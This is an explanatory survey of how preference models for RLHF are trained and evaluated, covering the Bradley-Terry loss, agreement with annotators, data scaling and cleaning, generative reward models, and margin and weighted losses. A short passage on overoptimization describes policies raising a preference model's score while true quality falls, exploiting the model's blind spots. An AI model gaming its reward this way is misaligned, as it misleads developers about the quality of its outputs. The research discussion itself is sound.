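# Training preference models: ensembles, alternative loss functions and the limits of modelling human preferences

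## How preference models are trained and how often they agree with people

A preference model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher the more people like the response. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses. They then use its scores in place of human judgement to train a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, because that training involves far more responses than people could read. Much of the literature calls a preference model a reward model, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

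*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present form, using simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict these picks, and a learning program then searched for behaviour that the network scored highly. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. Developers of language models later used the same method with text instead of clips.

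### From a choice to a score

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a preference model on the rankings. Finally, it trained the language model to write responses that the preference model scored higher. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses give 36). The basic unit of the data is one prompt, two responses, and the choice of an annotator, the person paid or asked to say which response is better.

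Other companies collect pairs directly. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to write a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, pick one, and mark the choice on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. It gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators at Anthropic chatted with the model and continued the conversation from whichever response they chose. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally.

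Pairwise comparisons became more common than ratings from 0 to 10 for two reasons. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare more consistently than they grade. Attempts to build a chat model on such ratings also mostly failed, as the researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in *RLHF 201*, a Latent Space podcast interview.

The preference model usually starts as a copy of a language model. A language model ends in a layer that assigns a value to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, gives this as the default design. Meta started from a checkpoint of its own chat model so that the preference model would have the same knowledge as the chat model. A preference model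 with less knowledge might fail to detect invented facts and reward them.

A newer design, the generative reward model, writes out a judgement of the responses before giving a verdict or score. *RRC* (2026) counts it as one of the two mainstream types, alongside models that output only a single number. But the pairwise training method described below still dominates in practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

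### The Bradley-Terry model

Annotators supply choices, and the network has to produce scores. The link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

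The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network predicts badly. Here the loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

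$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Suppose the network scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27. Training then moves the scores further apart if the annotator picked A and closer together if the annotator picked B. The size of the change is proportional to the predicted probability of the option the annotator rejected, which is 0.27 when they pick A and 0.73 when they pick B, so surprising choices move the scores most. Over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the probability implied by the score gap matches how often people choose A. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic regression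 on score differences.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability at 0.73 and the loss at 0.31, because 101.2 and 100.2 also differ by 1. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. This means the comparisons don't directly measure whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

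The formula assumes that each response has a single score and that the gap between two scores determines the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Christiano and colleagues modified this by adding a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. Some evidence supports the formula. Bai and colleagues sorted held-out comparisons by score gap and checked how often the higher-scoring response had won. The results lay very close to the logistic curve for a model trained only on helpfulness data, while a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. This check measures averages on conversations like those in the training data, so the results could be good even if the formula were wrong about particular people or particular pairs of responses.

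### What the score is for

Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-N, they draw N responses from the language model and keep the one the preference model scores highest. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16 when they collected data this way. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model itself, which is then called the policy. The policy writes a response, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

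OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score to keep the policy close to the starting model. The penalty was based on KL divergence, which measures how much more probable the policy's responses are under the policy than under the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities, averaged over the responses the policy now writes, and it is zero if the policy has not changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the KL divergence of best-of-N as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so even choosing from a very large number of responses stays fairly close to the starting model.

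Restraint is needed to avoid overoptimization, which means raising a preference model's score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. The model only approximates that quality, so a search for high scores will also find responses that it scores too highly.

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take an enormous number of new judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a preference model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work instead. They treated the scores from this "gold reward model" as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher score. They then trained smaller preference models on those labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. During optimisation, the gold score first rose and then fell. This set-up makes overoptimization easier to study, but the gold model's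 labels are perfectly consistent, while people get tired, contradict themselves and disagree with one another. The experiment can show what happens when a model imperfectly copies a known judge, but it doesn't establish whether human judgement behaves like such a judge.

### How often the models agree with people

The standard test of a preference model is its agreement with annotators, meaning the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Random guessing would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, to see whether a model could predict the choices of people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Meta tested separate models for helpfulness and safety. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a human check on two small preference models. *DualEval* (2026) compares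 one proprietary and one public model with people's choices on a chatbot arena, where users judge two systems' answers side by side.

| Source | Test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators in the training data | 72.4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators outside the training data | 69.6% |
| *Llama 2* | Helpfulness model, helpfulness comparisons | 63.2% |
| *Llama 2* | Safety model, safety comparisons | 64.5% |
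| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | 71.0% and 75.6% |
| *DualEval* | Proprietary model, coding and general prompts | 71.5% to 74.2% |
| *DualEval* | Proprietary model, mathematics | 87.5% |
| *DualEval* | Public model, all prompts | 57.3% to 70.8% |

The tests in the table differ too much for its figures to show progress over time. Agreement depends on the pairs as well as on the model. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7%, barely better than chance, where they had called the difference negligible or said they were unsure. A test set with more close calls therefore lowers the figure for every model. *DualEval* left out ties, which raises its figure. The high figure for mathematics is based on only 120 pairs, and in mathematics one answer is often simply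 right.

### What "fundamental" can mean

In his *RLHF 201* interview, given around the end of 2023, Lambert said that preference models reach 65 to 75% agreement wherever one looks, that people were trying other loss functions and other models to do better, and that "it's really a fundamental issue". This was a practitioner's judgement made in conversation, and he offered no experiment or proof. He had just said that people did not yet know how to train preference models particularly well, which sounds more like a problem of immature methods than a fundamental limit. Still, the range he gave has held up reasonably well outside mathematics. He has not softened his view, and writes in *Preference Data*, another chapter of his textbook, that accurately modelling human preferences is a problem nobody can ever completely solve.

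Whether Lambert is right depends on what "fundamental" means. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) defines a problem as fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, and tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it. The paper acknowledges that this distinction isn't sharp. Lambert's remark is less precise and could refer to any of three problems.

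One problem is noise in the labels. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators on only about 63% of comparisons. If people pick A over B 73 times in 100, a preference model with exactly the right scores will still fail to predict the other 27 choices, whatever loss function is used. How much of the missing accuracy comes from noise is an empirical question. Noise is the least serious of the three problems, because random mistakes average out over enough comparisons, so the scores can end up correct even though agreement never gets near 100%. Casper and colleagues classify annotators' careless mistakes as a tractable problem.

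Misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters can match how people choose, is a worse problem. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. A single score also can't represent the tastes of two groups that want opposite things. More data of the same kind only moves the model closer to its best approximation, which is still wrong. Casper and colleagues call this problem fundamental, whether the model represents one person or many.

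The remaining possibility is that no amount of data can determine what people value, in which case the values are said to be not identifiable. Casper and colleagues give an example. Annotators always see responses of type A as worth 1. They see responses of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and as worth 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook B's merits. They will choose A 60% of the time, although B is worth more on average. If the 10 were 1.1 instead, every choice would stay the same, but A would be worth more on average, going by the values the annotators perceive. A preference model could predict all of these choices as well as possible and still be unable to tell the two situations apart, so its rate of agreement with the annotators would not reveal the problem.

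Lambert did not say whether he meant noise or a more fundamental problem. He mentioned that people agree with one another only 60 to 70% of the time, which suggests noise, but he also traced the issue back to what it means to do RLHF at all, which suggests the problem is more fundamental.

Researchers who see preference models' imperfect agreement with people as a practical problem have tried more data, larger models, other loss functions, and ensembles, which combine the scores of several preference models. Critics of the design argue that a single score cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and that a single model cannot represent the preferences of people who disagree. The broadest objection is that people's choices, which the models are trained on, are a poor measure of what people value.

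## The case for more data and larger models

For years, developers improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text. The models' prediction error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same fraction. Preference models have been scaled up much less. Even Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 are tiny next to the text that a language model learns from. If the same law holds for preferences, the modest agreement between preference models and people may come from small networks, too few comparisons and careless labels, all of which engineers know how to improve.

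### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested whether preference models improve with more data and larger models. Paying annotators for tens of millions of comparisons would be too expensive, so the researchers used votes on public forums. For each question, they took two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with the higher net vote as preferred. They kept the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

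They first compared three forums: StackExchange, a network of specialist question-and-answer sites, and the more general Reddit and Quora. For each forum, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 pairs, and they trained another on StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly. RewardBench and RM-Bench both mix chat, safety, coding and mathematics pairs.

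| Training data | Chatbot users' choices | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |

The model trained on StackExchange performed best on every test. More surprisingly, a model trained only on votes about mathematics predicted chatbot users' choices as well as one trained on the whole site. The researchers conclude that general preferences carry over from one subject to another. Another possible explanation is that voters on every subject reward clear and correct answers, which a model can learn to recognise from any of them.

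The main experiment trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair only once. The researchers tracked the loss on 12 test sets and found three patterns.

On adversarial tests, the loss fell as a power law at every model size. These tests pair a good response with one that looks good but contains a planted factual error, goes off topic or leaves part of the question unanswered. This is encouraging, because a policy trained for high scores can exploit a preference model that misses such flaws.

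On six objective tests, which have right answers and covered coding, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, the result depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two and got worse on harder ones, such as graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

There was no such trend on subjective tests, which used choices by Chatbot Arena users, choices by the trained annotators of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, and labels that GPT-4 assigned under written guidelines. The loss levelled off early or even rose during training, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

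### Why taste did not improve

The Qwen team attributes this to style. Forum voters tend to prefer longer answers, and the models learned this preference first. Very early in training, they correctly ranked 82% of the held-out pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. With more training, the first figure stayed about the same while the second slowly rose, so the models became less dependent on length. If chatbot users or GPT-4 still favour long, heavily formatted answers, a model that no longer does will score worse at predicting their choices.

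To check this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts each choice from the score gap and differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. This separates the effect of style from the rest of the score. After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly behind. But the loss still didn't fall with more training data, which the researchers call an open question.

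The researchers' explanation fits the HelpSteer2 results least well. Adjusting for style barely changed those results, so style can't be why more data failed to help. The researchers suspect that forum voters and annotators also differ in other ways, and they name emotional and cultural preferences as factors they didn't measure. If they are right, more votes from the same forums won't help, because the model is learning the forum voters' preferences instead of the annotators'.

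Training on the forum votes still helped when the team then trained the models further on ordinary preference data. With the roughly 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2, training on the votes first raised the 72-billion-parameter model's agreement with chatbot users from 64.8% to 66.7%, and its score on RM-Bench's coding questions from 60.8% to 69.3%. With a dataset of 800,000 comparisons, the gains shrank to about one point on each. When the team trained a policy against a preference model prepared this way, the policy's scores on in-house tests rose by 1 to 8 points. For matters of taste, the researchers expect better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences to help more than further scaling.

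### Cleaner labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the best evidence on annotation. The company Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, many with labels written by AI systems, and kept 26 million. The selection worked as follows:

1. A language model described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Annotators used these notes to check a small set of pairs. They could use search engines, run code and consult AI systems, but had to make the final judgement themselves.
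2. The researchers trained a preference model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. Wherever it was wrong or unsure, they pulled similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
3. Several language models voted on the labels of these new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.
4. No people took part in the last stage, which covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The researchers compared each existing label with the predictions of the preference models from the earlier rounds, and asked language models to judge again where they disagreed.

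The researchers then measured what each part contributed, using an average over several benchmarks. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set alone. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Human annotation added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 when they had search and other tools as well. Swapping the labels of the rejected pairs and training on them improved the model further, which suggests that many of the original labels were the wrong way round.

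The best model trained only on the 26 million selected pairs has 8 billion parameters and agreed with Chatbot Arena users on 77.3% of comparisons. The strongest earlier open models, which have 70 billion parameters, agreed on 64.2%. An experimental version that also learned from the swapped pairs reached 79.8%. This is the strongest single result for the engineering view, because the model was small, used the ordinary loss function and improved on the kind of test where forum votes had brought no progress. Both scores are also above the 65 to 75% agreement that Lambert said he saw wherever he looked.

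The cause is uncertain. The same data gave only 70.6% with a different 8-billion-parameter base model, Alibaba's Qwen3, so the base model accounts for almost seven points. Skywork's public sources also contain many comparisons of chatbot responses, which resemble the test far more closely than forum answers do. The two results are compatible if more data improves predictions of taste only when it records similar people's choices on similar material.

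Nvidia focused on expertise instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. They could search the internet but, unlike Skywork's annotators, could not use language models. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale. The researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another and dropped the pair if these were more than two steps apart. Nvidia's best models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with right answers. Both scores were about ten points above those of earlier models.

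The annotators' judgements in the finished dataset are very consistent, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is partly because the filter removed outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs, which the researchers thought might be too subjective. Such filtering makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness, but it would also hide any real differences in what people want.

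More recent, more automated methods raise the same question. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about 109,000 pairs, including Nvidia's and an earlier Skywork set. They had a large language model judge each pair and kept only those where its verdict matched the existing label. For the final stage of training, they chose 5,000 pairs that their half-trained model had judged correctly in two to six out of eight attempts, since a model learns little from pairs it always gets right. Filtering by agreement with a large language model removes mistakes, but it also removes accurate records of tastes that the large model doesn't predict.

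### Models that explain their verdicts

A scalar preference model produces its score in a single pass over the text, so it can't work through a calculation or check a claim step by step. A generative reward model writes a critique before giving its judgment, which lets it do both. A pairwise model compares two responses to a prompt in writing and names the better one, while a pointwise model critiques one response at a time and ends with a score.

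Human comparisons rarely come with an example critique to imitate, so developers usually train preference models that write critiques by reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques of the same pair of responses. Each critique gets a reward of 1 if it ends by choosing the response the annotator preferred, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the critiques that scored above the group's average more likely.

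The weakness of this method is that a model can guess. With only two possible verdicts, a wrong argument often leads to the right one, which rarely happens in mathematics problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with the short justifications that Nvidia's annotators had written. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 44%. These percentages are approximate because another language model made the comparisons. The researchers then gave extra reward to critiques that made the same main points as the human ones, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out Nvidia comparisons from 71.3% to 73.8%.

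Rubrics are another way to discipline the critique. A rubric is a list of criteria that the model writes down before it judges. In *CE-RM* (2026), the model derives the criteria from the user's request and scores each response against them separately. Chen and colleagues argue that the criteria should depend on the pair, because two responses often differ in only a few ways that matter. Their model works in four steps:

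1. It lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material (a factual error, a broken instruction) or immaterial (length, decoration).
2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and gives a verdict.

A model that can see both responses may invent criteria to justify a choice it has already made. To prevent this, the researchers hid the responses from the language model that wrote the example rubrics, and showed it only the request and the list of differences. In the reinforcement learning stage, a wrong verdict received no reward, and a right one received more if the stated differences matched those in the checked examples. They also capped the number of differences that counted, so the model couldn't increase its reward by listing dozens.

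Reward models that write critiques also let developers spend more computation on each judgement, either through longer reasoning or by taking a majority vote over several critiques. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.8% on JudgeBench at low effort and 86.2% at high effort. Voting helped less in the paper's results for J1, a generative reward model with 70 billion parameters. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised J1's score from 72.9% to 73.7% on questions with right answers, and from 66.3% to 67.0% on Chatbot Arena users' choices. Longer reasoning helps most when there is something to work out, and it is less obvious what a model should work out when people simply like one answer better.

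### Do generative models still trail?

Lambert's textbook says that on evaluations of preference models, generative ones "tend to be behind" the existing kind.

The chapter still read this way in late November 2026, although its sources on the subject date from 2024 and 2025. The fairest check is to train both kinds on the same data. Two 2026 papers did this and got opposite results.

In *RRC*, a generative model clearly beat a scalar one built from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that generative models trained in the usual way lost badly to scalar ones. The table shows its results for one of four base models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The scalar model, the usual generative training and the paper's own method ranked in the same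 order on the other three.

| Training method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| Generative, pairwise verdict | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| Generative, separate scores | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| Generative, Bradley-Terry loss | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 |

A likely reason for the conflict is that the data in *RRC* included explanations written by people, so the generative model had good critiques to learn from. Feng and colleagues gave their models no examples, and some of the failures were probably formatting errors. But a published generative model that had learned from examples did no better on their tests, so this isn't the whole explanation.

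The last row of the table shows their own method. The model writes a critique of each response and then answers whether the response is good. The probability of "Yes", averaged over several critiques, replaces $e^{r}$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. Pairs that the model currently gets wrong count more in training, as they do for a scalar model. Without this weighting, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 81.6% to 62.1%. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore outperform a scalar model trained on the same comparisons, but its accuracy depends heavily on how developers train it.

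A generative model's advantage at ranking also doesn't guarantee better scores for reinforcement learning. In *RRC*, most of that advantage disappeared when the model was used to supply those scores. Developers usually take the probability of the verdict word as the score, but after a written argument that probability often collapses and is a poor measure of how much better a response is. To fix this, *RRC* compares the policy's responses with one another and scores each by its number of wins, which requires many more critiques.

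Among published open models, Lambert's remark still largely holds. Chen and colleagues report the best average of any open model, but their comparison leaves out *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The scalar Skywork model built on the same Qwen3 base as theirs scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, against their 76.1%. It was also trained on hundreds of times as many pairs, so the gap is stronger evidence for the value of data than for the merits of either design. Size matters too. In tests by Zongqi Wang and colleagues, scalar models led at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved much more with size. Their own 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model and 74.6% for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task.

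### Right answers and matters of taste

The best models score above 95% on the original RewardBench, so it no longer separates good models from very good ones. It also contains accidental clues. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts the answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under a heading. The table below uses newer tests. The first three consist mostly of questions with right answers, and the last records which response Chatbot Arena users preferred. PPE is a benchmark with a separate part for each kind of test. INF-ORM is the best of the earlier open scalar models.

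| Model | Type | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 75.4 | 70.2 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, best 70B models | Scalar | 82.4 | 73.7 | – | – |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 8B | Scalar | 92.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 77.3 |
| The same, with swapped pairs | Scalar | 96.0 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 79.8 |
| J1, 70B | Generative | 82.7 | 60.0 | 72.9 | 66.3 |
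| *RightDiff*, 8B | Generative | 76.1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 73.1 | 59.8 | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted | – | 86.2 | – | – |

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 64.7% on RM-Bench for an earlier Skywork model, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 72.1% for the same model. The general-purpose models in the table are also old, and current ones would probably judge better.

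The larger differences are still informative. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 19 points higher than INF-ORM on correctness and 13 points higher on users' preferences. Written reasoning helps a great deal where an answer can be checked. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests long responses, found that most scalar models got about 70% of mathematical reasoning pairs right, while generative models exceeded 90%. Scalar models still led that benchmark overall.

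Chatbot users' choices reflect both taste and correctness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tried to isolate taste using 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in a pair are grammatical and free of factual errors, and annotators preferred one for its originality, style or emotional effect. Four scalar models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, which is close to guessing. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for generative reward models and concludes that judging taste may require written reasoning.

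The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The 81.8% is one generative model's English score, and the other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%. Two of the scalar models also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues ran a wider range of scalar, generative and general-purpose models on the same benchmark, none reached 64%. Their own 32-billion-parameter model agreed with Nvidia's annotators on 83% of held-out comparisons, but with the judges of creative writing on only 62%.

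## The case for a different loss function

Skywork's best models combined better data with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, while other researchers keep the data and change the loss. They argue that annotators often supply more information than the standard loss can use, so a better loss could improve a preference model without new comparisons.

The standard loss uses only which response won each comparison. Meta's annotators also marked how much better the winner was, but the loss treats "significantly better" and "negligibly better" alike. It cannot represent ties, so researchers either make annotators choose or discard tied pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, did both for an Nvidia dataset. They did not let annotators call two responses equally good, and they then dropped the 22% of pairs on which the annotators' judgements cancelled out. When an annotator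 ranks more than two responses, the loss treats each resulting pair as a separate judgement. It also makes no allowance for wrong labels.

In the formulas below, $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the standard loss is $-\log \sigma(d)$.

### Margins

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap:

$$-\log \sigma(d - m)$$

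The margin depends on how much better the annotator rated the preferred response. *Llama 2* reports testing two versions. The small one runs from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better", and the large one runs from 3 down to 0. The margin is based on the assumption that a stronger preference should produce a wider score gap, and engineers decide by hand how much wider.

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 0.5 higher than the rejected one. The standard loss is 0.47, and its gradient, which determines how strongly this pair pushes the two scores apart, is 0.38. Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.97 and the gradient to 0.62, the same values the standard loss would give if the model scored the rejected response 0.5 higher. The gradient is now about 1.6 times as large, and it doesn't fall back to 0.38 until the gap between the scores reaches 1.5.

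The margin also changes the score gap at which the loss is lowest. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, the standard loss is lowest at a gap of 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back into 73%. If each of those judgements has a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.65, which the formula would convert into 84%, so the gap no longer matches how often annotators choose A.

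Adding a margin improved Meta's helpfulness model only a little. Its agreement with annotators rose from 62.5% of comparisons to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. Most of the improvement came on pairs marked "significantly better", where the large margin raised agreement from 79.1% to 80.7%. On pairs marked "negligibly better" or unsure, the large margin lowered agreement from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margin also split the scores into a high cluster and a low one. Meta saw this as a reason to work on calibration, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how the scores are spread.

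A year later, Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to diminishing improvements once the company had more data. This makes sense if the strength marks mainly reduce the amount of data needed. A single mark of "significantly better" suggests a wide gap between two responses, which many choices between similar responses would also reveal without strength marks.

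Some work still uses margins. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a preference model that ignores the distance between responses can overfit, particularly when the labels are noisy. It replaces Meta's fixed margins with dynamic ones.

### Weights and ratings

The HelpSteer2 researchers used the strength of preference as a weight instead:

$$-m \log \sigma(d)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. It gives strong preferences more influence without requiring a minimum gap between scores. The difference from a margin matters most for pairs that the model already separates well. At a gap of 5, the standard gradient is 0.007. A weight of 3 raises it to 0.02, while a margin of 3 raises it to 0.12, so the margin keeps pushing apart scores that are already in the right order.

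Another option is to train on ratings instead of comparisons. The loss is the squared difference between the model's score for a response and the annotator's rating of it. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4. This approach assumes that annotators use the scale in the same way for every prompt. In return, the scores have a fixed meaning. A 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt, whereas the scores of the HelpSteer2 team's best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the test set.

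Before this work, nobody could compare the two approaches fairly, because public datasets contained one kind of label or the other. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate both responses in each pair and then compare them. The ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90, but the comparisons captured finer differences. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

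The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter models on about 6,800 of these pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The second column of the table is for models trained first to predict the ratings and then on the comparisons.

| Loss | Trained on one kind of label | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
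| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

On average, the weighted loss beat the standard one by 1.2 points and came within 0.3 of the ratings model. The paper concludes that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss makes full use of it. The standard loss was still the best of the three Bradley-Terry versions on reasoning, with 97.9% against 96.0% for the weighted loss. Its lower average came mostly from difficult chat questions.

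The success of the combined training has a theoretical explanation. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on ratings also lowers an upper bound on the number of pairs in the wrong order. For example, if two responses deserve ratings of 1 and 3, a model that is less than one point off on each must still put them in the right order. The proof assumes the ratings are correct, so it doesn't help where annotators' ratings are inconsistent.

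Absolute labels can also be useful even when they barely improve agreement with annotators. For Llama 2's safety model, Meta added a loss term that trains the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Agreement rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that fell below a fixed score, and which a developer could therefore catch, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Comparisons alone can't supply such a cut-off, because they don't fix a zero point for the scores.

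### Rankings, wrong labels and hard pairs

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. It assumes that a person picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}}$$

With scores of 1, 0 and −1, this is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. The loss is the negative logarithm of that number, and with only two responses it becomes the standard loss. Like Bradley-Terry, it makes the strong assumption that adding a response to the set never changes the odds between the others.

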